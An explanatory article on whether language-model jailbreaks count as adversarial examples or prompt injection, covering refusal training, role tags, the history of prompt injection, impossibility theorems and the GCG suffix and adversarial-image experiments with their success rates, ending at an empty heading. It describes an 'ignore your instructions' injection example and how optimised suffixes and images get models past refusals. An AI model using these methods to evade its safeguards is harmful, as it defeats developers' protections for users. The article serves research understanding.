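# Jailbreaks of language models: are they adversarial examples, and are they a kind of prompt injection?

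## How a chat model is built to refuse, and what the three terms mean

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as racist abuse or help with a crime. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers work hard to make them decline certain requests, but users have been getting around these refusals since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, often with ordinary typed text.

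Most writing on jailbreaks also uses two related terms. A prompt injection is an attack that uses text in a model's input to make the model depart from its intended instructions. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model make a mistake. Some writers treat the three as separate, while others count one as a kind of another. Knowing what a chat model takes as input and where its refusals come from makes the disagreement easier to follow.

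### Where refusals come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(reply | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × P(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂) × …

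Like other language models, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, and the chat itself is that sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from a company that distributes openly available models, presents this as the first thing a newcomer should understand.

Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to answer questions or withhold answers. They then fine-tune the base model, or train it further, on text laid out as conversations, until the most likely continuation of a question is an answer.

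Refusal training happens in this later stage. The developer may train the model on prohibited requests followed by refusals. Alternatively, people or another model score the model's own replies, and the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring replies more probable. Both methods make the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the prohibited ones used in training. The probability of a compliant reply does not normally fall to zero, and the model does not check a list of forbidden subjects when it answers.

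Safety training can also be stricter for one part of a model's output than for another. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models write out a chain of thought, or working, before the final answer. OpenAI did not train the chain of thought to the same safety standards as the answer. In its guide to the models' input format, OpenAI (2025) tells developers not to show the chain of thought to users because it may contain harmful content.

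Refusal training works well against plain requests. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports this rate for six OpenAI models from 2025 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. When the requests were sent without any trick, the rate ranged from 0 to 4%, which is about a dozen successes in 313 for the model with the highest rate.

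Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how answers were judged and how many tries the attacker got. The judge may be a person or another model, and has to decide whether a vague or half-useless answer counts. Some tests require less judgement. When Ye and colleagues attack agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), they count a success only if the agent uploads a particular file to an outside server. The attacker may get one try or hundreds. If each try independently has a 4% chance of working, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

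### Whose limits they are

Developers publish rules on how their models may not be used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, prohibits using the company's models to promote hateful behaviour or violent extremism, produce illegal drugs, run scams, or develop weapons, from explosives to biological agents. It also prohibits sexual content involving minors, explicitly including fiction and role-play.

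A usage policy binds users, and it overlaps only in part with what the model will refuse. Anthropic forbids opening a new account to get around a ban, for example, but refusal training could not enforce that rule because a single request doesn't reveal that the user was banned. Anthropic's products also include what the company calls real-time safeguards, which may block or limit certain outputs. According to the policy, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. People with legitimate work in some restricted areas, such as computer security, can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

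These safeguards are often filters, separate programs that check the user's message or the model's reply and block it if it looks prohibited. A product may therefore have two defences, the model's trained tendency to refuse and an independent filter, so a jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail on the product.

Developers who build applications on top of the model add further limits through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the user's messages. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI divides authority: OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

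Suppose a supermarket sets up a recipe assistant and instructs it in the system prompt to talk only about food. A customer asks for a limerick about football. The model isn't trained to refuse limericks, and a sports site using the same model might want them, so only the supermarket's instruction rules this one out. If a customer asks for racist abuse, the model is trained to refuse regardless of the system prompt. Much of the confusion over terms comes from using one word both for getting around the supermarket's instruction and for getting around the model's training.

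### One sequence of tokens

The supermarket's instruction and the customer's request reach the model in a single string, which software assembles before the model runs. Hugging Face gives an example in which the system prompt tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string starts with a marker for the system's text and the pirate instruction, followed by a marker for the user's text and the question about helicopters, and ends with a marker that opens the model's turn. The model continues from there, replying in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food.

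These markers, called role tags, mark whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. If the sequence doesn't end with the model's tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Tag formats differ between models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, and a model performs far worse with the wrong tags. Each new input repeats the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies. A developer can write the first few characters of a reply, and the model will continue from them as if it had written them itself.

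The gpt-oss format has five roles, which OpenAI ranks from highest to lowest priority for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The developer message contains what most people call the "system prompt", while OpenAI uses the system message for things like the current date. When the model looks up the weather or opens a web page, the result comes back as a tool message in the same sequence, so a page by an unknown author ends up a few hundred tokens away from the application's instructions.

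Ye and colleagues describe how the model is meant to interpret the tags: it should treat text from a tool as information, never as commands, and give system prompts priority over user messages. No separate mechanism enforces this ranking, whereas an operating system has one that checks a program's permissions before it can open a file. In a chat model, the tags are tokens among other tokens, and every part of the sequence can influence the next prediction, so the model follows the ranking only as far as it has learned to in training.

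### Jailbreak

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to give out a pancake recipe. A user who asks for one gets a polite refusal. Another user asks for a short play set in a kitchen, and one of the characters recites the quantities of flour, milk and eggs. The second request is a jailbreak. It contains no code and doesn't break into any system, but by doing what the user asked, the model gave out the recipe it was trained to withhold.

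The word "jailbreak" is older than language models. It may come from Unix, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, a "jail", and where people wrote tools to break out. iPhone owners began using the word in 2007 for removing Apple's restrictions on the device, and owners of games consoles used it the same way. By February 2023 the press was applying it to ChatGPT. Jailbreaking a chat model is fairly similar to jailbreaking a phone or console, since a user removes restrictions that the vendor placed on a product. However, a phone stays jailbroken until the vendor repairs it, while a jailbreak of a language model usually lasts for one conversation and doesn't change the model's weights.

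### Prompt injection

The standard example of prompt injection is a translation service. Its builder writes an instruction asking the model to translate the text that follows from English into French, and the software adds whatever the user submits. One user submits a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and print a fixed phrase, and the model prints "You have been hacked!" instead of a French translation. The user made the model do a different task from the one the builder set, but didn't have to overcome a refusal, because any model would print that phrase if asked.

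Riley Goodside published the original version of this example, with a jokier phrase, in September 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, and asked it to keep translating regardless. GPT-3 still printed the phrase. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, a long-familiar flaw in databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In SQL injection, a program builds a command by pasting a username into a template. An attacker enters a "username" that contains another command, and the database runs it, perhaps deleting every record.

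Databases have a good remedy for injection, which is to send the command and the data separately. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. His doubt is understandable, since a language model receives everything in one sequence.

Jon Cefalu of the security company Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, calling it "command injection". According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged the report within half an hour, and Preamble kept it private until 22 September. The name "prompt injection" first appeared on 13 May 2022, when a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like,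 a prompt-injection attack". Willison, who first used the name four months later, has since credited that post as the first use.

In the translation example, the diverting text comes from the user, so it is a direct injection. An indirect injection is placed in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the user may never see it.

### Adversarial example

The adversarial example is the oldest of the three ideas in machine learning. By 2004 researchers had noticed that spammers could get past simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. The name dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues studied neural networks that label photographs. They calculated changes to a picture's pixels that were too small for a person to notice but made the network change its label, for example from "school bus" to "ostrich".

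Researchers can't change a word by an invisible amount, so they have settled for changes to text that should preserve its meaning. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists several from earlier work, including flipping a single character and replacing words with synonyms.

An adversarial example must have a correct answer that the model gets wrong. In the narrow sense of the term, it must also differ only slightly from an ordinary input. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) includes two altered versions of a film review that originally promised patient viewers they would be rewarded with "some fine acting". One attack program, TextFooler, changed "fine" to "wondrous" and "rewarded" to "recompense". The result is less grammatical, but a reader still takes it as praise, so a classifier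 that labels it unfavourable has made a mistake. A second attack program, BAE, changed "fine" to "bad". This version should not count as an adversarial example, because the review has become less favourable and a classifier that labels it unfavourable is right.

### Two questions

The first question about jailbreaks is whether they are adversarial examples. The film review stayed close to an original, and it had a correct answer that the classifier could get wrong. The kitchen play has no obvious original, and its recipe may be accurate, in which case any error the model made is not a factual one.

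The second question is whether jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection. People have mixed up the terms almost from the start. Preamble's paper on its discovery of prompt injection has "handcrafted adversarial examples" in the title, and Anthropic bans "jailbreaking or prompt injection" in a single clause. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, complains that people who have never heard of SQL injection take his term "prompt injection" to mean putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he would call jailbreaking. Published definitions conflict, but part of the question does not depend on them, namely whether the same weakness in the model lets both attacks through and whether a defence against one helps stop the other.

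## Theory: does a jailbreak meet the definition of an adversarial example?

Most jailbreaks do not meet the narrow definition of an adversarial example, because they don't stay close to an input that the model handles correctly. Whether jailbreaks meet the wide definition depends on whether giving a prohibited answer counts as a mistake.

### The narrow definition

The narrow definition comes from work on image classifiers. A classifier f takes an image x, which to a computer is a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and returns a label. Suppose the correct label is y and the classifier gets it right. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which

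f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixels, ‖δ‖ measures their size (for instance, the largest change to any one pixel), and ε is the upper limit on that size. Researchers set ε low enough that y is still the correct label for the altered picture.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked a wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus, and searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network give that label. They set no limit on the size of the change in advance, but found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random changes were far less effective. On handwritten digits, the network still classified 51% of images correctly with random noise strong enough to make them hard to read, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large left none classified correctly.

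A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) specified that the small changes are chosen to be worst-case. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a very simple classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the label by the sign of the total. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε lowers the total most by changing every input by exactly ε, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total falls by ε × m × n.

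Suppose an image classifier has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and weights of size 0.1. An image scores +0.6, which means "cat". The attacker moves every input by 0.01, a hundredth of its range, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0 to −0.4, which means "not a cat". If the attacker moved each input up or down at random instead, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 0.03. With 100,000 inputs, changes of 0.0001 chosen the same way as in the attack would lower the score by the same 1.0.

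When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger ε of 0.25, but people could still read the digits easily.

They also argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, since much of a network behaves almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The arithmetic still shows that tiny changes can be enough to change a label, but it may not explain why real image networks fail. It also doesn't carry over directly to typed text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

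### A matching definition for a chat model

A chat model returns a piece of text, so the natural replacement for a wrong label is a set of prohibited replies. Call the set B, and write M(p) for the model's reply to a prompt p. A jailbreak is then a prompt for which

M(p) ∈ B

The same prompt can produce different replies, so a more careful version would require the probability of a reply in B to exceed some stated level.

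*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) represents the set of objectionable replies as a function that returns 1 for an objectionable reply and 0 for any other. The attacker has to find a prompt that gets a reply that scores 1. Researchers have built this function in several ways, such as checking whether the reply opens with a particular phrase, or having another language model or people judge it.

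*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, stays closer to the form of the image definition. In its definition, the attacker starts with a plain request that the model refuses and transforms it into a jailbreak prompt. A judge then checks whether the model's reply fulfils the original request. The judge doesn't see the jailbreak prompt, because its wording may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

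These two versions can give different results. Suppose a developer has prohibited recipes for both pancakes and waffles, and an attacker who wants a pancake recipe gets a waffle recipe. The yes/no function counts this as a success, but the judge in *SoK* does not. Neither version has an equivalent of ε. In *SoK*, the plain request corresponds to x and the transformation to δ, but the transformation can be as drastic as the attacker likes.

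### Where the definitions differ

Both definitions require a correct answer. Almost anyone can give the correct answer for a photograph by looking at what it shows, but refusal is the correct answer to a prohibited request because the developer decided so. Another developer could allow pancake recipes and train the same base model to provide them, and the kitchen play would then no longer be a jailbreak.

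The boundary of the prohibited set is also vague. "Harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacks against language models is making little measurable progress. Even people have trouble judging what is harmful, since someone without the right expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

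The narrow definition also requires an ordinary input that the adversarial example closely resembles. For a jailbreak, the obvious candidate is the plain request. Automated searches often produce jailbreaks that contain this request word for word with extra text attached, but the extra text may be long gibberish, which is hardly a small change. Other jailbreaks don't contain the request at all. The kitchen play, for example, shares almost no words with a plain request for a pancake recipe.

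Rando and colleagues explain why closeness matters a lot for images but little for jailbreaks. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. The limit on δ rules out such swaps. A developer who never wants the model to give out a pancake recipe doesn't need a limit, because the recipe is prohibited whatever the prompt was.

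This claim is slightly too strong, as one of Rando and colleagues' own examples shows. A user can paste in a prohibited text and ask the model to repeat it. The reply contains prohibited text, but the user learns nothing from it. Some providers also let approved customers get replies that they withhold from everyone else. So whether a reply is acceptable still depends on context, but the distance between two prompts is a poor measure of that context.

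A jailbreak does not have to escape human notice, because the person who types it is the attacker and there may be nobody else in the conversation to fool. However, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists defences that reject prompts with unnatural wording, which give an attacker a reason to write fluent English. A fluent prompt can still be very different from the same request stated plainly.

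### Is a jailbroken reply an error?

The most direct objection to calling jailbreaks adversarial examples is that they aim for a different kind of output. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, write that attacks on classifiers aim to make the model err, while jailbreaks aim to bring out unsafe outputs. A classifier that labels a bus as an ostrich is wrong, but the recipe in the kitchen play may be accurate, and the attacker hopes it is. Despite this distinction, the survey lists jailbreaks as one of two main types of adversarial attack on language models.

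The objection is convincing only if the recipe is the only thing to judge. But a chat model also either refuses or complies with each request, and the developer has a view on which is right. One can therefore treat the model as a classifier with two labels, "refuse" and "comply". The correct label for both the plain request and the kitchen play is "refuse". The model refuses the plain request but complies with the play, which is an error even if the recipe is accurate.

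Evidence from inside models gives the reply some support. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that researchers could turn refusal on or off in 13 openly available chat models by changing each model's internal activity along a single direction. This suggests that refusing is partly separate from knowing the answer.

The reply works less well in some cases. A locksmith and a burglar could type exactly the same question about locks. If the developer wants only the locksmith to get an answer, no single label is correct for that prompt. Image classifiers seldom have this problem, because the correct label for a picture rarely depends on who submits it.

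If refusal is treated as a decision, a jailbreak causes an error, but it may not be the small change to an input that the narrow definition requires. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued against that definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), well before chat models were common. They adopted the wide definition, which counts any input designed to make a model err, however far it is from other inputs.

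Their reason was practical. Many researchers presented small changes as a security threat, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes invisible. They could not find a compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could spend weeks calculating subtle stickers, but could also knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by how much freedom the attacker has:

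| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks or sounds like a real input | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
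| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam that has to deliver its advertisement |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Most jailbreaks are closest to spam, in that the prompt can take any form as long as it conveys what the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any prohibited reply doesn't have even that constraint.

However, Gilmer and colleagues do not fully answer Shayegani and colleagues, because they too assume that a successful attack causes a labelling error. Calling jailbreaks adversarial examples requires both the wide definition and the view that complying with a prohibited request is an error. I find no comparable argument that jailbreaks meet the narrow definition, except perhaps for those that make a very small edit to a refused request.

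### Can training rule jailbreaks out?

Apart from the question of definition, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training cannot eliminate every jailbreak from a model.

They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

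P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- Whatever the prompt, sentences from the bad component have an average score no higher than γ, which is a negative number.
- The components remain distinguishable. However much text from the bad component has come before, its next sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio is on average greater than some positive number β.

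Then for any tolerance τ, however small, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + τ. The prompt needs at most about this many sentences:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/τ + log 4)

The proof works by making the bad component more and more probable. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

An attacker who writes a prompt typical of the bad component makes the second fraction large. Suppose the rude component has a weight of one in a million and β is 2. Each rude sentence in the prompt then multiplies the odds of rudeness by about 7.4. Seven sentences make the odds roughly even, and ten make them nearly 500 to 1 in favour of rudeness. For a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives nine sentences. Because the required length depends on the logarithm of α, if further training made rudeness a thousand times rarer,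 the attacker would need only three or four more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which in this example means two to three more for a hundred replies. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a system prompt that calls for good behaviour also fails to prevent the attack, although the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

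They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract a real model's bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's output. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem's assumptions include that the model has a component that keeps showing the behaviour in question. People sometimes leave out the assumptions and summarise the theorem as showing that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. A model that is rude once in a million sentences and always apologises straight afterwards has a non-zero probability of rudeness but no component that stays rude, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Whether real models contain such components for dangerous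 behaviour is an empirical question, and a disagreeable copy of one 2023 model is limited evidence. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, whereas useful instructions for a crime would usually take many.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without dividing the model into components. A function is surjective if every possible output has some input that produces it. The paper proves that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, are almost always surjective, whatever their training.

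The proof relies on the fact that each layer of a modern transformer adds a bounded correction to its input. The correction is bounded because the layer rescales the input to a standard size before computing it. If the input were a single number, the graph of the output would be a diagonal line with a bounded wobble. That graph has no breaks and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so every number is the output for some input. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to the long lists of numbers that real layers process.

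This result assumes an attacker who can feed any numbers into the network, whereas the user in an ordinary jailbreak can only choose tokens, each of which the model turns into a fixed list of numbers. It also doesn't cover replies that the model produces one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge both limits, and add that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it. They also note that a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective. An attacker might therefore have to supply all the prohibited information in the input, like the user who asks the model to repeat a pasted recipe.

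A developer who can't train jailbreaks away may not be able to filter them out either. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect, if time-lock puzzles are secure. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve. The attacker hides a prohibited request inside one. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

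Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, so the result doesn't show that filters fail on existing products. But it brings back something like the narrow definition's invisible change. The filter replaces the human observer, and the attack has to look like an ordinary prompt but doesn't have to resemble any particular one.

### The cost of having no limit

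Dropping ε makes the definition more realistic but removes a convenient measure of robustness. With a fixed limit on the size of the change, researchers can compare two image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, and can sometimes prove that no change within the limit will alter a label. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreak research has no equivalent. A defence may stop every attack its designers tried, but there is no agreed set of remaining attacks to test it against.

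Measuring success is harder too. Many automatic judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. A model that refuses every request would therefore get a perfect safety score despite being useless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

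Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples for image classifiers, because a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms. A user might ask separately how much flour goes with two eggs, how much milk to add and how hot the pan should be, and get a pancake recipe without any single answer containing all of it.

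The older standard also had problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later work had shown 18 proposed defences against small changes to images to be weaker than first reported. Rando and colleagues accept that this simpler problem remains largely unsolved, but they still recommend narrow, formal problems to researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically. They mention limiting the attacker to a fixed number of tokens before the request as one option, although most researchers have preferred to study attackers without such a limit.

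## Experiments with jailbreaks found by automatic search

To find an adversarial photograph, researchers choose the output they want and have a program adjust the picture until the model gives that output a high enough probability. In mid-2023, three teams published attempts to use this method on chat models that refuse harmful requests. It worked easily when the model accepted images, but it hardly worked with text until one of the teams improved the search.

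### Text attacks that failed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing search programs, ARCA and GBDA, on three language models. GPT-2 was not trained to chat or to refuse. A version of Meta's LLaMA was trained to chat but not to refuse. Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, was trained to do both. The programs could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message to try to make the model produce a particular abusive phrase of one to three tokens.

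The better program, ARCA, succeeded in 84% of trials on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. The 8% may be an overestimate, because a trial counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. In one case, Vicuna's reply contained swearing directed at the user, followed by an explanation that it was a joke.

Refusal training might have made Vicuna robust, or the search programs might have been poor. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the programs on problems with known solutions. GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but it will produce a closing bracket instead if the right text comes before "Barack". The team found rare continuations like this by brute force, trying up to a million pieces of preceding text for each problem. They then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find text that produced the same continuations.

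ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to choose, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Attacks that miss most of the solutions known to exist can't show that none exist for Vicuna, so the team drew a conclusion about the attacks and left open whether the models are robust.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked three models that accept pictures as well as text. Their program started with an image of random pixels and adjusted them until the model began its reply with the chosen abuse. This worked in every trial on all three models, and the changes were small. These models were built around language models much like the ones in the text tests, and they convert a picture into the same kind of lists of numbers that represent tokens. So some input to the language model did produce the abuse, though perhaps not one that corresponds to any text. They conjectured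 that a better search would find text that worked too.

### Why images are easier to search

A program that attacks an image uses the gradient, which predicts how a slight change to each input number would affect the probability of the chosen output. If making a pixel slightly brighter would raise that probability, the program does so, recalculates the gradient and takes another small step. The predictions are fairly accurate because each step is small.

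Inside the model, a token is also a list of numbers, and the gradient shows which way to change them. However, the program can't change them only slightly, because numbers very close to those for "lamp" don't correspond to any token. It has to switch to another token, whose numbers may be very different, so the gradient's prediction may be wrong.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks became relatively trivial when the attacker could use any numbers in place of tokens. This suggests that the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens, not from any special robustness of language models.

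An image also gives the attacker far more choices than text does. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an open model in which an image takes up as much room as 32 tokens. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of the required size, compared with 10¹²⁸ possible texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Having more choices doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed, and Qi and colleagues warned that better text methods might narrow the gap between text and image attacks.

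### Making an agreeing reply probable

Zou and colleagues found such a method about a month after Carlini and colleagues published their conjecture. Their program adds a suffix, a short string of tokens, to the user's unchanged request. It chooses the suffix to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

Call the request r, the suffix s and the agreeing opening t. For the model that withholds pancake recipes, t could be "Here is a pancake recipe". The program looks for the suffix that minimises

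−log P(t | r, s)

This quantity gets smaller as the opening gets more probable. An attack on an image classifier looks for the change δ that minimises

−log P(wrong label | x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The two objectives are nearly the same, except that the target is an agreeing opening instead of a wrong label. The limits on the attacker differ, because the suffix has a fixed length but can contain any tokens, and the whole message doesn't have to resemble an ordinary one.

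Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the reply because a request has many satisfactory answers and they wanted one suffix that would work for many requests. A model that has begun to agree also tends to carry on, because it continues whatever text is already there. The opening has to mention the request. If the program targeted only a word of agreement, it might find a suffix that told the model to ignore the request and tell a joke, and the model would agree to that instead.

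The search starts with an arbitrary suffix. For each position, the program uses the gradient to list promising replacement tokens. It then runs the model on a random sample of these replacements to measure how probable each one actually makes the agreeing opening, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "lamp", "moss" and "tin", and the suffix has two. With "lamp lamp" after the request, the pancake model has a 1% chance of beginning "Here is a pancake recipe". The program uses the gradient to pick two of the four possible single-word changes to test. It finds that "tin lamp" gives 3% and "lamp moss" gives 8%, so it keeps "lamp moss". In the next round, "tin moss" gives 40%. The quantity to be minimised has fallen from 4.6 to 2.5 to 0.9, and the model may now give out the recipe because of two words that have nothing to do with pancakes. The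 program could have tried all nine possible suffixes here, but a real model has tens of thousands of tokens and the suffix is longer, so the program needs the gradient as a rough guide to which changes to test.

The method is very similar to an earlier one, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there. Considering every position made a surprisingly large difference. When the goal was to make Vicuna produce an exact harmful sentence, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the sentences and the new method for 88%.

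### What the suffixes did in 2023

Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions that many later teams have reused. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. For each of two open models, they used 25 of the instructions to search for a single suffix, then tested it on 100 others. The suffixes worked for 98% of the new instructions on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2, whose refusal training was stronger. Suffixes found with AutoPrompt, an earlier search method, worked for 98% and 35%. A jailbreak that works across many prohibited requests is called universal.

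The team then tested whether the attacks transfer, meaning they also work on models they weren't made for. They made suffixes using Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, added them to 388 instructions, and sent the results to commercial models whose inner workings they couldn't see.

| Model | Plain request | One suffix | Best of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
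| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts an instruction as a success if any of four suffixes worked, which is a more generous test. For PaLM 2, a Google model, the team also looked at eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if at least one complied.

The attacks probably succeeded so often on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly a copy of the model under attack. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer better between a model and its copy. Claude 2 may have done well because its chat interface seemed to filter some messages before the model answered. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, since the suffixes had some success on models from several companies. Zou and colleagues suggest that models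 trained on similar text may share some of their weaknesses.

Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. Early on, the suffixes improved on both the open models and the commercial ones. Later they kept improving slightly on the open models but got worse on the commercial ones, apparently because they had started to rely on peculiarities of the open models used in the search.

### One image, many kinds of request

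Qi and colleagues collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and adjusted an image to make MiniGPT-4 as likely as possible to produce those sentences. They used no harmful requests to make the image. They then gave the model the image with each of 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each request and checked the replies by hand.

In some versions they started with a photograph of a panda and limited the change to each colour value, most strictly to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In another, the image could look like anything. They also used AutoPrompt to search for a text of the same length as the image, which took about 12 times as much computing. The table gives the share of replies that complied.

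| Kind of request | Ordinary panda | Slightly altered panda | Unrestricted image | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of particular groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4 was not very safe to begin with, since it complied with about half the requests in two of the categories when shown an unaltered picture of a panda. The 66 sentences contained insults but no disinformation or instructions for crimes, yet the altered images made the model more willing to provide those too. The model also abused groups that the sentences hadn't mentioned, including religious minorities and disabled people.

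Qi and colleagues compare this to teaching a model a new task with a few examples. They suggest that the picture acts like brief further training that puts the model into a generally harmful mode. The results fit that explanation, but 40 requests to one small model are limited evidence. The results for the optimised text fit less well, because it made the model less willing to help with violence and crime than it was with no attack.

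### Changes that a reader cannot see

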